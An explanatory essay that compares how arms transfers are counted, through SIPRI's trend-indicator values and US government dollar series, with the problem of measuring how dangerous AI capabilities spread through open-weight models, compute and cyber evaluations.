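# Measuring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities: lessons from arms trade statistics

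## What it means to measure the spread of a weapon or a capability

Arms transfer statistics are figures for the weapons that pass from one country or armed group to another. Governments, the United Nations and independent researchers have compiled them for about sixty years. A transfer occurs when a weapon, component or capability passes from one holder to another, whether by sale, gift, lease or licence. In recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) has raised a similar counting problem. Some AI systems can help their users break into computer networks, and some may be able to help them make biological or chemical weapons. Governments would like to know how many actors can use such systems and how fast that number is growing. This growth is called diffusion, however the actors got the capability.

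Good data are scarce on both the arms trade and the spread of AI capabilities. For most legal trade, customs officers in both the exporting and importing countries keep records, so anyone can look up how much wheat one country sells another. Perlo Freeman (2018), in *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?*, a study for the World Peace Foundation, found no equivalent routine for arms and concluded that even the total value of the legal arms trade is hard to estimate. Efforts to measure the spread of AI capabilities began only a few years ago, and much of what spreads never goes through customs.

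### Why anyone wants the figures

Perlo Freeman gives the traditional reasons for counting weapons. An unrestrained trade can destabilise a region, fuel civil wars and breed corruption, and legislators and citizens need clear data to have a say in what their government exports. These reasons also apply to AI, but people mostly want figures on AI to know how much time they have before dangerous capabilities spread.

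Estimates of how far the AI systems anyone can download lag behind the leading ones can be used to forecast when a capability will spread. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, warned that the lag might be only five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Two systems that AISI tested in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen. If the lag holds, downloadable equivalents would be due between September and November. However, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that the institute's earlier measurements do not predict whether downloadable systems will repeat those particular jumps.

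Governments also want to know whether their controls work. An effective export ban should show up in the figures as fewer or later deliveries. For AI, delay is the realistic hope. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that because hardware and algorithms keep improving, a capability that only a few rich developers have at first will slowly reach developers with much less computing power. Controls can then influence when others get it and for what purpose, but probably not whether they do. If that is right, nearly every control would eventually look like a failure in a statistic that recorded only whether a capability had spread. It is more useful to measure how long a control delayed the spread, which requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

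The delay matters because defenders can use it. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), separate two effects of cheaper computation. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability, while the performance effect lets each actor do more with the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and the success of any defence depends on the interval before others follow. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Power companies could use it to overhaul their network security, and health agencies could use it to stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also takes a given level of diffusion as a fact and looks for ways to reduce the resulting harm.

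People disagree about whether the spread of a capability can be prevented, and the disagreement affects what needs measuring. Those who hope to keep a capability away from terrorists indefinitely need a nearly complete list of its holders, because any holder they miss could be the dangerous one. Toner thinks this hope is misplaced because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls so fast. On that view, it is enough to know roughly when the capability will spread. Toner also points out that a policy can aim at the frontier (the most advanced systems of the day) or at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Counting giant computing clusters helps track the frontier but reveals little about who can run last year's best system on a few chips.

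### The choices behind a transfer statistic

Anyone who compiles transfer statistics has to make a few decisions before they start counting, and many of the differences between published totals come from those decisions.

Anyone measuring spread has to decide which items count. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, there is no internationally agreed definition of "arms", and governments report on different lists. SIPRI keeps the most widely cited database of arms transfers and restricts it to what it calls major weapons. Its *Sources and methods* includes artillery from a calibre of 100 millimetres and most drones from a loaded weight of 150 kilograms, but excludes rifles, ammunition and trucks. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but some limit is needed because public information is too thin for anyone to track everything. A dataset's coverage is the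 share of the real flow that it records, and a short list with high coverage can be more useful than a long list with many gaps.

The compilers then need a unit. Counting pieces works well enough within one type of weapon, but adding a frigate to ten tanks gives a meaningless total. Prices can be added across types, but buyers and sellers often keep them secret, and gifts have no price. SIPRI instead gives each weapon a score, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which is meant to reflect military capability rather than the sum paid. Statistics on AI have the same problem, since nobody has a way to convert chips, downloads and test scores into a common unit.

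Figures for the arms trade depend heavily on which stage of a deal they record. A deal can take years to go from order to delivery, with an authorisation (the government's permission to export) in between, and the weapons may be used later still or never. According to Perlo Freeman, the US Congressional Research Service put the world's arms orders in 2015 at $79.9 billion and its deliveries that year at $46.2 billion. Because orders and deliveries are different events, comparing one country's orders with another's deliveries would be meaningless. Authorisations are even less precise, because some licensed equipment never ships and some licences set no quantity. In the second quarter of 2017, the United Kingdom issued or amended 11 "open" licences for Saudi Arabia, which covered 216 categories of equipment without any limit on number or value.

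A transfer is harder to attribute when several countries contributed to the product. In 2025 the United Kingdom delivered two engines to the United Arab Emirates for tanker aircraft from France, and SIPRI records the engines as a separate British transfer. When several states build a weapon together, SIPRI attributes the delivery to the state where final assembly took place. It enters "unknown" for any party the evidence does not identify. AI will produce harder cases. If a company in one country modifies a model from a second country and rents it out from servers in a third, it is not obvious which country is the supplier.

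Any measure of spread depends on its sources. SIPRI uses only open sources, among them newspapers, company reports, parliamentary records and blogs. These sources often conflict, so its researchers make cautious estimates and put the uncertain figures in brackets. The Congressional Research Service does not disclose its sources. Perlo Freeman suspects some of them are US intelligence, which may make the figures better informed, but outsiders cannot check them.

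### Flow, stock and the ability to use

A transfer statistic measures a flow, meaning what changed hands over a period. A stock is what a holder has at one moment. For a country's tanks, simple bookkeeping connects them:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + imports + home production − exports − losses and retirements

A database of international transfers covers only imports and exports. A country that builds its own tanks can own thousands and hardly appear as a recipient. Another may import 200 tanks in a year and scrap 200 old ones, so the database records a large flow even though the country's tank fleet has not grown. Researchers often use data on flows partly because deliveries leave contracts and press reports, while weapons sitting in depots leave fewer records.

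Possessing a weapon is also different from being able to use it. An army can do little with a tank if it lacks a trained crew, fuel, ammunition and spare parts. SIPRI's database leaves out ammunition and repair services, so two armies with identical entries may have quite different capabilities.

### Models, weights and compute

In AI, the thing that spreads is usually a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. Programmers train a model on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, along with the chips that supply it.

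A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. It is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. "Open source" is a stricter term that also covers the materials used to build the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition requires.

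Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on new data, to adapt it to a task. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes. The same technique can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing them is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones.

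Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Some are meant to detect dangerous capabilities, which here means the ability to give real help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Researchers cannot run a real test with biological weapons, so they rely partly on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a related task with and without a model's help.

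In late 2026 the strongest models are closed, and the best open-weight ones are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, at the top of a general index on 3 December. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models, about three months behind. The comparison covers only models that the public can use, and developers may have stronger ones in house.

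### A tank and a file

A country that exports a tank has one fewer, but a developer that releases a file of model weights still has the file, as does everyone who makes an identical copy. Stocks of weights therefore can't be tracked by subtracting exports, and a single release can create any number of holders. The developer also can't recall the copies. Websites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

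A tank has to travel by ship or rail, and somebody may photograph it on the way. A model file can cross borders as ordinary internet traffic, without customs paperwork. Nuclear inspectors have been able to monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to do without. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck. That seems right for finished models, but it is less clearly right for the chips needed to train the largest ones, which are physical goods with manufacturers and shipping papers.

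A model's purpose is also harder to identify than a weapon's. SIPRI can limit its count to equipment with a military purpose that is destined for armed forces or similar bodies, but a model file has no comparable marker of its purpose or intended user. An engineer can use a model to find and repair a flaw in a program, and a thief can use the same skill to exploit it. The great majority of people who download a model mean no harm. A count of downloads therefore gives some indication of availability but very little of threat.

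Weapons age slowly enough that air forces buy second-hand fighters, but AI models are outranked within months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. By December, AISI had built a series of harder tests and two models had solved the hardest. An older model keeps its abilities even as its rank falls. If it can help a beginner break into a certain kind of network, it can keep doing so as long as such networks exist, and it will probably get cheaper to run.

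Having an AI model, like having a tank, is different from being able to use it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed the company's own computers within three days and it stopped taking new subscriptions. The company still planned to publish the weights so that other organisations could run the model on their machines. Someone who has the weights but not the compute gains rather little, and many users lack the skill or motive to use a model for harm. A customer with a password can also use a closed model every day without ever possessing it, which has no good parallel among tanks.

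The same questions therefore apply to every system of measurement, whether it covers howitzers or model files. What do its compilers count, and in what unit? At what point do they record it, to whom do they attribute it, and how do they know? What do they leave out? When would someone who read the figures correctly still reach a wrong conclusion?

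## SIPRI's arms transfers database and its unit of military capability

SIPRI publishes its data on major weapons, which go back to 1950, in two forms. A register lists individual deals, with the supplier, recipient, type of weapon, numbers ordered and delivered, and years. It shows, for example, how many howitzers Poland received from South Korea. A set of tables gives the same deliveries in trend-indicator values, totalled by country and year. Readers need these totals to tell whether Poland imported more weaponry than Japan.

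### From a delivery to a number

SIPRI begins the calculation with core weapons, whose production costs it can find in open sources. According to Perlo Freeman, most of them are American, because the United States publishes its weapons' unit costs, and SIPRI converts those costs into constant 1990 prices. It then assumes that cost is a rough guide to military worth. *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, an appendix to SIPRI's 2007 yearbook, gives the example of a $10 million combat aircraft, which SIPRI treats as twice the resource of a $5 million aircraft and a tenth the resource of a $100 million submarine.

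Many weapons have no published cost. SIPRI's researchers compare each of these with the core weapon from the same period that has the closest description, so they judge a 1960s fighter against another 1960s fighter. They compare weight, speed, range and payload, then electronics, engines, armament and materials. They use this comparison to assign a TIV to one new unit of the weapon.

A weapon that has already served in another armed force counts for 40 per cent of the value of a new one. If the supplier significantly refurbished or modified it before delivery, it counts for 66 per cent. The rest is multiplication:

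TIV of a delivery = value of one new weapon × condition factor × number delivered

SIPRI illustrates the method with four deliveries from 2025. None involves refurbished weapons, so the table below adds a case from the SIPRI fact sheet *Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel 2012).

| Delivery | Value when new (million TIV) | Condition factor | Number | Total (million TIV) |
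|---|---|---|---|---|
| New F-15 fighters, United States to Qatar, 2025 | 75 | 1 | 6 | 450 |
| Used Rafale fighters, France to Croatia, 2025 | 55 | 0.40 | 4 | 88 |
| Trent-700 aircraft engines, United Kingdom to United Arab Emirates, 2025 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| K-9 self-propelled guns, built in Australia under South Korean licence, 2025 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Refurbished Leopard-2A4 tanks, Germany to Singapore, 2011 | 4 | 0.66 | 59 | 155.76 |

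By these values, 59 refurbished tanks count for about as much as two new F-15s, so a fairly small number of aircraft makes up much of the world total. In *Global trends in arms transfers, 2019–23*, Wezeman, Djokic and colleagues counted 1,451 combat aircraft delivered in 2014–23 that could strike distant ground targets. These alone accounted for 24 per cent of the volume of all major arms delivered in that period.

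The condition factors are crude. The same 40 per cent applies to a fighter with five years' service and to one with thirty, although SIPRI acknowledges that the real differences between used weapons may be huge. To be more precise, SIPRI would need to know the condition of each aircraft or tank, which buyers and sellers rarely publish.

When SIPRI lists components separately, as it does with the engines, it subtracts their value from that of the aircraft, ship or vehicle to avoid double counting. In this case, SIPRI credits the United Kingdom with 12 million TIV that it would otherwise have credited to France.

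SIPRI counts the K-9 guns built in Australia in full as a transfer from South Korea, because a South Korean company licensed the design. It used to count only the average share of parts that the producing country imported from the licensing one, according to the edition of SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* that accompanied the figures for 2001. That share was hard to estimate, and the margins of error were large. In 2006 SIPRI switched to counting the whole weapon and recalculated the series back to 1950.

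This rule can substantially affect a country's total. In 2011 American factories built about 55 Lakota helicopters under a German licence. According to Holtom and colleagues, the helicopters were worth 121 million TIV, about a tenth of Germany's arms exports that year, although the United States both built and used them.

Annual totals fluctuate because large weapons arrive in batches. Germany's exports fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011, and its share of the world total fell from 10 to 4 per cent. SIPRI therefore compares five-year periods, usually as an average per year, which steadies the figures for the largest exporters much more than for the others. Wezeman and colleagues warn that even large changes between five-year periods are generally a weak sign of a trend, especially for small and medium suppliers, because one or two contracts can account for the change.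 France's exports rose by 47 per cent between 2014–18 and 2019–23, largely because it won several competitions to sell the Rafale.

### Where capability and price part

In 2011 Chile was receiving used Marder infantry fighting vehicles from Germany. The reported price for all 146 was €7.3 million (about $9.5 million), or $65,000 each. SIPRI values a new Marder at 1.75 million TIV and a used one at 0.7 million, so the 146 vehicles come to about 102 million TIV, or more than ten TIV per dollar.

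The reported price of the Lakota deal was $3 billion for 345 helicopters, including $2 billion for twenty years of support. The remaining $1 billion works out at $2.9 million per helicopter, and SIPRI values each one at 2.2 million TIV. Price and TIV are therefore reasonably close, but only if one knows to exclude the support. A dollar still bought about fourteen times as much TIV in the Marder deal.

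Many prices are secret, and SIPRI gives two other reasons for not using them. Where a price is public, it nearly always covers spare parts, ammunition and training as well as the weapons. The terms of payment, such as discounts and low-interest loans, usually stay private. A table of sales would also leave out gifts, so it would largely miss the arms sent to Ukraine, which has recently received more than any other country, mostly as aid.

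People still often read TIV as money. A chart by Kuek Ser for the broadcaster PRI described it as a unit "expressed in US dollar at constant 1990 prices". IndexMundi's *Arms exports (SIPRI trend indicator values)* labels its figures in millions of US dollars and defines a zero as less than half a million dollars. The mistake is understandable because the values of the core weapons were originally costs in 1990 dollars. It also persists because TIV figures are sometimes close to dollar estimates. SIPRI's figure for Germany in 2011 was close to two such estimates, a match that Holtom and colleagues put down to pure coincidence.

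A reader who mistook TIV for dollars would think the global arms trade several times smaller than it is. Perlo Freeman reports a total of about 31 billion TIV for 2017, while SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade*, a separate estimate based on what governments report, gives at least $138 billion for 2022. The years differ, and the financial estimate covers far more than major weapons. SIPRI advises against comparing TIV with a country's national income or military budget, and recommends using it for trends over time and shares of the total.

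A few economists have used the difference between volume and price to estimate how weapons prices change. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and later the State Department, published a dollar series for the arms trade in *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* (WMEAT). *Prices and quantities in the arms trade* divides this series by SIPRI's volume series. If one series records what buyers paid and the other how much they got, the ratio should behave like a price index for weapons. The paper finds that this implied price moved plausibly as the market changed, and that countries imported less when it rose. Smith and Tasiran (2005), in *The demand for arms imports*, used the same ratio for 52 countries between 1981 and 1999 and also found significant price effects.

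This is some evidence that TIV measures a real quantity, since dividing by an arbitrary number would be unlikely to yield a sensible price. But it is weaker than it looks. The dollar series includes small arms, which SIPRI leaves out, so the ratio also changes with the mix of goods. And if SIPRI misses some of a country's imports, the volume will be too low and the implied price too high. An economist who measures demand by SIPRI's volumes will then find that high prices go with low imports, even if price had no effect on buyers.

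### What SIPRI counts and what it leaves out

Most of SIPRI's thresholds concern size. For example, the database includes ships of at least 100 tonnes and radars with a range of at least 25 kilometres. A smaller vessel can still qualify if its top speed in kilometres per hour multiplied by its tonnage reaches 3,500. A 60-tonne patrol boat with no other qualifying feature is therefore included if its top speed is 60 kilometres per hour, but not if it is 50. SIPRI generally excludes small arms and ammunition, but it includes guided shells, the heavier guided bombs, and portable guided missiles, such as those that a soldier fires from the shoulder at aircraft.

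SIPRI's figures are a poor guide to where people are fighting. Sub-Saharan Africa had more states in active armed conflict in 2019–23 than any other region, but none of its states was among the top 40 importers. Wezeman and colleagues explain that these countries lack the money for more major arms and that their wars are often fought mainly with small arms. The ordinary artillery shells that allies have sent to Ukraine also add nothing to Ukraine's total.

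SIPRI also leaves out services and the transfer of technology. It counts every fighter that a local factory builds under a foreign company's licence, but records nothing when the company teaches local engineers to design one. A country's recorded imports can therefore fall while its capability grows. China's arms imports dropped by 72 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as it built more of its own weapons, and South Korea's fell by 54 per cent partly for the same reason.

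SIPRI has had particular trouble with drones. An earlier version of its methods page, with examples from 2021, included drones with a loaded weight of at least 20 kilograms, and SIPRI has since raised the minimum to 150. The higher limit does not apply to one-way attack drones, which fly into their target and explode, because SIPRI classes them as missiles. The database therefore excludes a 100-kilogram drone that returns to base but includes a one-way attack drone of the same weight.

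The best-known example is the Iranian Shahed-136, which weighs 200 kilograms and carries a 40-kilogram warhead. Wezeman and colleagues call such weapons very slow surface-to-surface missiles, in essence flying bombs. Iran had supplied Russia with at least a thousand of them by the end of 2023. Yet the thousands of long-range armed drones and drone-like missiles delivered by all countries in 2014–23 made up only a tiny share of the world total. SIPRI justifies this by saying that they are worth much less than combat aircraft or advanced missiles, both in money and militarily. That argument is fair for a single drone but less convincing for a large salvo, whose effect depends partly on how many missiles the defender has left to shoot it down. SIPRI's unit cannot reflect this because it adds up weapons one by one.

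SIPRI defines transfers broadly. It includes sales, gifts and manufacturing licences, as well as any loan or lease of at least three months. The supplier and the recipient can each be a state, a rebel force or an international organisation. SIPRI excludes weapons that a government receives only for evaluation and aircraft that an air force operates mainly to carry ministers.

The supplier must also hand the weapons over voluntarily, so SIPRI has always excluded captured weapons and those that defectors bring. An army that captures a hundred tanks gains as much as one that buys them, but the database doesn't count the captured tanks.

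SIPRI has reversed its position on illegal deliveries. The 2001 and 2007 editions of its methods, and the web page with examples from 2021, explicitly included weapons that moved without proper authorisation from the supplier's or the recipient's government. The current page, with examples from 2025, explicitly excludes them without explanation. SIPRI generally applies changes to the whole series. If it did so here, some shipments that appear in older yearbooks are no longer in the data.

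The practical effect of the new exclusion is probably modest, because SIPRI's data never included clandestine transfers that no party made public, as Mehrl and Thurner (2024) point out in *The Interwar Period International Trade in Arms*. SIPRI also seems to apply the exclusion narrowly. Its latest figures still include Iranian weapons transfers to the Houthi rebels in Yemen, which Yemen's recognised government did not authorise.

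### Whose export is it?

SIPRI credits a joint product to the country of final assembly, which hides the other partners' work. Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom designed the Typhoon fighter together, but a Typhoon assembled in Britain counts only as a British export. Older editions of SIPRI's methods allowed "multiple" as a supplier while it was unclear which country would deliver.

SIPRI attributes weapons to the country that supplies them, regardless of who pays. In 2025 at least 25 states agreed to buy major arms from the United States for Ukraine, and SIPRI counts these weapons as American exports to Ukraine. That makes sense in a statistic about where weapons come from, but it means that Germany's export figures show only part of what Germany has done for Ukraine.

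Licensed production has caused the sharpest dispute. In 2021 SIPRI listed Russia as the second-largest customer of Ukraine's arms industry over the previous five years, with about 20 per cent of its exports, although Ukraine had banned all military sales to Russia in 2014. A deputy head of Ukraine's state arms company called it absurd to think that two warring nations would supply each other. The Kyiv Post's *Despite Swedish institute’s claim, Ukraine says it stopped selling weapons to Russia* traced much of Russia's share to 15 An-148 transport aircraft, which a Russian factory in Voronezh had built under a licence that the Ukrainian company Antonov granted before the war. Antonov said that it had supplied no parts after 2014 and had ended the agreement in 2015.

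SIPRI replied that the status of the licence was unclear and that it had relied on a Ukrainian media report that production continued under it. It conceded that the Russians might have used parts from before the ban or replaced the Ukrainian parts with their own, and it offered to re-evaluate the entry if it received a clear and authoritative source. If the entry was an error, SIPRI's current method made it much larger. Ukraine was supposed to supply about 30 per cent of the components, so under the rule that SIPRI gave up in 2006, each aircraft would have counted for about a third of its value. Under the present rule, each counted in full, provided the licence was still valid.

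### The figures for 2021–25

The volume of arms transfers in 2021–25 was 9.2 per cent higher than in 2016–20, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). SIPRI's *International arms transfers*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, reports that no five-year period since the end of the cold war had a higher volume. The United States supplied 42 per cent of the total, followed by France with 9.8 per cent and Russia, whose exports had fallen by 64 per cent, with 6.8 per cent. Ukraine became the largest recipient, with 9.7 per cent of all imports, up from 0.1 per cent in 2016–20, and Europe became the largest importing region for the first time since the 1960s.

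George and colleagues list several caveats to these results. The United States became notably more secretive about its arms exports to Ukraine in 2025, which makes them hard to estimate reliably, although public information indicates that the Trump administration cut military aid that year. SIPRI could not identify who supplied the four pieces of artillery and at least one air defence system that the rebel Rapid Support Forces received in Sudan's civil war. SIPRI also thinks it may have underestimated Algeria's imports, which fell by 78 per cent in its data, because the Algerian government is often secretive and there were unverified reports of new deals with Russia.

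The doubt about Algeria's imports also affects the figure for Russia's exports, since SIPRI attributes Russia's decline largely to smaller deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt. In the extreme case, Algeria imported as much as before and Russia secretly supplied everything missing from the record. By a rough calculation, Russia's exports would still have fallen by nearly half, rather than the recorded 64 per cent.

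According to Military Africa, Igor Korotchenko, who directs a Russian centre that studies the arms trade, argues that an earlier SIPRI figure for Russia's decline in arms exports was flawed because Russian officials had stopped publishing detailed export data. His explanation is plausible, although he has an obvious interest in the matter. SIPRI estimates conservatively when information is thin, so a country that becomes more secretive will tend to look like a smaller exporter. Other evidence points to a real fall, however. Russia's share of India's arms imports dropped from 70 per cent in 2011–15 to 40 per cent in 2021–25, as India turned to France, Israel and the United States. Russia also had only about 68 combat aircraft on order for foreign buyers at the end of 2025, compared with 936 for the United States, though secrecy may hide some Russian orders.

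SIPRI's later corrections also indicate how reliable the shares are. In 2021 it put the American share of exports in 2016–20 at 37 per cent, and it now puts it at 36. Russia's share for the same years has gone from 20 to 21 per cent, France's from 8.2 to 8.8 and China's from 5.2 to 5.5. Five years of new information and several rule changes have therefore moved the largest suppliers' shares by about a percentage point at most. This comparison cannot account for deals that never come to light. Small exporters' figures are also much less stable. Poland's exports rose by 4,387 per cent between the two latest periods, because it had exported almost nothing before it began sending weapons to Ukraine.

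### Who decides what a fighter is worth

Researchers have complained about SIPRI's values for decades. In *Arms Transfer Data Sources*, Brzoska (1982) judged SIPRI's definition of arms too narrow for serious research on the economic and social consequences of the arms build-up. He also found the pricing in both SIPRI's data and its American counterpart's very confusing, and concluded that no good source existed. SIPRI has since added radars, engines and gun turrets, but it still leaves out much of what Brzoska wanted included.

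In 2018, Perlo Freeman criticised how SIPRI sets its values. SIPRI publishes no complete list of them, although a patient user can work out most weapons' values from the downloadable data. It did not disclose the criteria for comparing a weapon with a core weapon. A single team member set the values, and nobody inside or outside SIPRI had reviewed them since the early 2000s.

Some of this still applies. On its methods page, SIPRI lists the features its researchers compare but does not explain how much weight each one carries, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation. It also does not say who sets the values or whether anyone reviews them. SIPRI may have changed its internal practice since 2018, but it has not told its readers. It also keeps the evidence behind each entry in its internal records and does not publish it, which Ukraine's state arms company complained about in the case of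 the An-148.

Perlo Freeman's most striking example is the Su-30MK, a Russian fighter to which SIPRI gave the same value as the American F-35. Most air forces would not rank the two as equals, because the F-35 is a stealth aircraft and the Su-30MK is not. SIPRI's own examples also include an odd comparison. It valued an F-35 at 55 million TIV in 2021, the same as a Rafale, but it values the latest F-15, an update of a 1970s design, at 75 million. The F-15 is larger than the F-35 and carries more, which raises its value when aircraft are compared by weight and payload. Production cost may also play a part, since mass production lowers the F-35's unit cost without making it any worse in combat.

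SIPRI acknowledges in its appendices that cost is an imperfect guide, because the price of a core weapon may include development work for other programmes or a hidden subsidy to keep a manufacturer in business. It also points out that an F-16 is worth far more to a well-trained air force than to a poorly trained one, and that TIV ignores the difference. The appendix for 2001 stated that the indicator "does not measure military value or effectiveness". By 2012 Holtom and colleagues were describing it as a measure of military capability, and the current page uses the term military resources. "Resources" is the most accurate of these terms, because the unit roughly reflects what it would take to build the equipment that a country received.

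Despite all this, Perlo Freeman considers TIV the best quantitative measure of conventional arms transfers, because the production costs of American weapons give it an objective basis. An odd value for one aircraft also distorts a trend less than a comparison between countries. If SIPRI overvalues the Su-30MK by the same amount every year, Russia's exports look too large throughout, but the trend is about right as long as the mix of weapons stays similar.

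*Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (2018) uses TIV because it is consistent over time and makes different weapons comparable. *Separable and Semiparametric Network-based Counting Processes applied to the International Combat Aircraft* (2020) instead counts deliveries of combat aircraft from SIPRI's register. Combat aircraft are so large and expensive that the data on them are highly reliable, and countries tend to share such advanced technology only with close allies. Counting deliveries avoids having to judge the value of a Rafale relative to an F-15, but this count leaves out ships, tanks and missiles.

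## Dollar values of the arms trade: US government series and national reports

SIPRI has to judge what a fighter is worth. A statistic in dollars avoids that judgement by using the price the buyer and seller agreed on. Money is the right measure when a finance ministry needs to know what its imports cost or an exporting government wants to know what its arms industry earns abroad, but it is a poorer guide to how much weaponry changed hands.

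Aid is the most obvious problem, because some weapons are gifts with no price and others have a price that the recipient does not pay. The US government sells arms to other governments through its Foreign Military Sales programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) puts the programme's total for fiscal 2024 at $117.9 billion, of which allies and partners paid $96.9 billion. A State Department aid fund covered another $11.8 billion. The total is a fair guide to the value of what the United States supplied, but it overstates what foreign governments spent by more than a fifth.

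Credit distorts prices less visibly. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for some tanks in one interest-free payment ten years later. If it could earn 5 per cent a year on its money, the tanks really cost it about $61 million, but the statistic will show $100 million. Sellers also offer offsets, which are promises to invest in the buyer's economy or buy its goods. Holtom and colleagues conclude that because of offsets and aid, the price of many deals reflects neither what the weapons cost to make nor their military usefulness.

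Most contracts also include services. Perlo-Freeman cites an estimate by Congress's auditors that services make up about a third of the value of Foreign Military Sales contracts. A country that buys ten fighters with twenty years of maintenance can therefore look like a bigger arms importer than one that buys fifteen and services them itself.

### Two American series

For decades, two US government publications gave dollar figures for the global arms trade. One was WMEAT, which also covered military spending. The other was an annual report, begun in 1982, by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress.

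*Conventional Arms Transfers to Developing Nations, 2008-2015* (Theohary, 2016), the 2016 edition of the CRS report, gives the value of orders and deliveries for eight calendar years. Its values include ammunition, spare parts, military construction, training and other services, so its scope is much broader than SIPRI's. It leaves out transfers to rebel groups. Despite the title, some of its tables cover the whole world, and its definition of a developing nation is broad enough to include Qatar, the leading buyer in that category in 2015, with orders worth $17.5 billion.

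According to the Federation of American Scientists, the CRS report drew on government databases that were unclassified but unpublished. CRS revised its figures with every edition, and Theohary warns readers to use only the latest. A researcher who compared 1995 figures from one edition with 2015 figures from another might mistake a revision for a trend. CRS adjusted for inflation but not for exchange rates, so a fall in the euro could look like a fall in French exports.

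Both publications had trouble with American exports, which go through two channels. In Foreign Military Sales, the Pentagon buys from a manufacturer, sells to the foreign government, and records the orders and deliveries. Perlo Freeman considers these records comprehensive and accurate, as far as an outsider can tell. In direct commercial sales, the manufacturer sells directly to the foreign customer under a State Department licence. Records of these deliveries are so poor that compilers have had to guess or leave the sales out.

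### The revision of 1997

WMEAT's compilers used to count the commercial deliveries that exporters reported against their licences. Exporters gave their licences to the Customs Service, which returned them to the State Department, and staff there entered the shipments in a databank. By the mid-1990s this system was failing. Reported deliveries fell from 44 per cent of authorisations in 1987 to 13 per cent in 1991 and 4 per cent in 1996, when exporters reported $1.08 billion of deliveries against $26.8 billion authorised.

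A change of definition explains a little of the final drop. Authorisations covered only goods up to 1995, and from 1996 they also covered agreements for services such as technical assistance. But reported deliveries also fell by 61 per cent in 1996, and they would have been less than 6 per cent of even the 1995 authorisations.

The 1997 edition of WMEAT stopped using reported deliveries, which it called unacceptably incomplete, and turned to the only alternative, the value of authorisations. Authorisations had some connection with real trade because an exporter applying for a licence had to show evidence of a sale, such as a signed contract, but nobody knew how many of these sales ended in a delivery. "As a temporary expedient", WMEAT assumed that exporters delivered half of what the State Department authorised for each country, and it spread the deliveries over the three or four years that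 a licence lasted.

They chose a half because it was the middle of the possible range, and had no evidence for that figure in particular. Using it raised the reported value of commercial exports in 1996 from $1.08 billion to $10.6 billion. The reported value of total US arms exports rose by an average of 45 per cent for 1986–96 and nearly 60 per cent for 1990–96, although the exports themselves had not changed.

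The compilers also reported that commercial sales now made up 52 per cent of US arms exports over the decade. One can use this share to estimate what the other exports were worth, and then what the total would be under other assumptions.

| Treatment of US commercial sales, 1986–96 | Commercial deliveries ($ billion) | All US arms exports ($ billion, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 | 109 |
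| Count reported deliveries | 48 | 157 |
| Assume half of authorisations were delivered | 119 | 228 |
| Assume all authorisations were delivered | 237 | 347 |

The highest total is more than three times the lowest, though all four describe the same trade.

The revision also affected comparisons between countries. The compilers estimated other countries' exports from US government sources, which might miss small arms, spare parts and services. If those estimates were too low, the higher American figure would exaggerate the American share of the world's arms trade. The compilers did not think this a serious problem, because they believed their new method was more likely to underestimate American deliveries than to overestimate them.

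### From half to all

The compilers planned to replace the 50 per cent with an evidence-based figure. Instead, according to Perlo Freeman, later editions of WMEAT assumed that exporters delivered everything they had permission to deliver. CRS left American commercial sales out of its report because it doubted the quality of the data. For 2015, WMEAT put the world's arms trade at $192 billion, more than four times the CRS figure for deliveries.

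A third estimate, of at least $88.4 billion for 2016, falls between them. Bromley and Trittenbach calculated it in *The financial value of states' arms exports*, a section of SIPRI's 2018 yearbook, by adding up the figures governments had published for their own exports.

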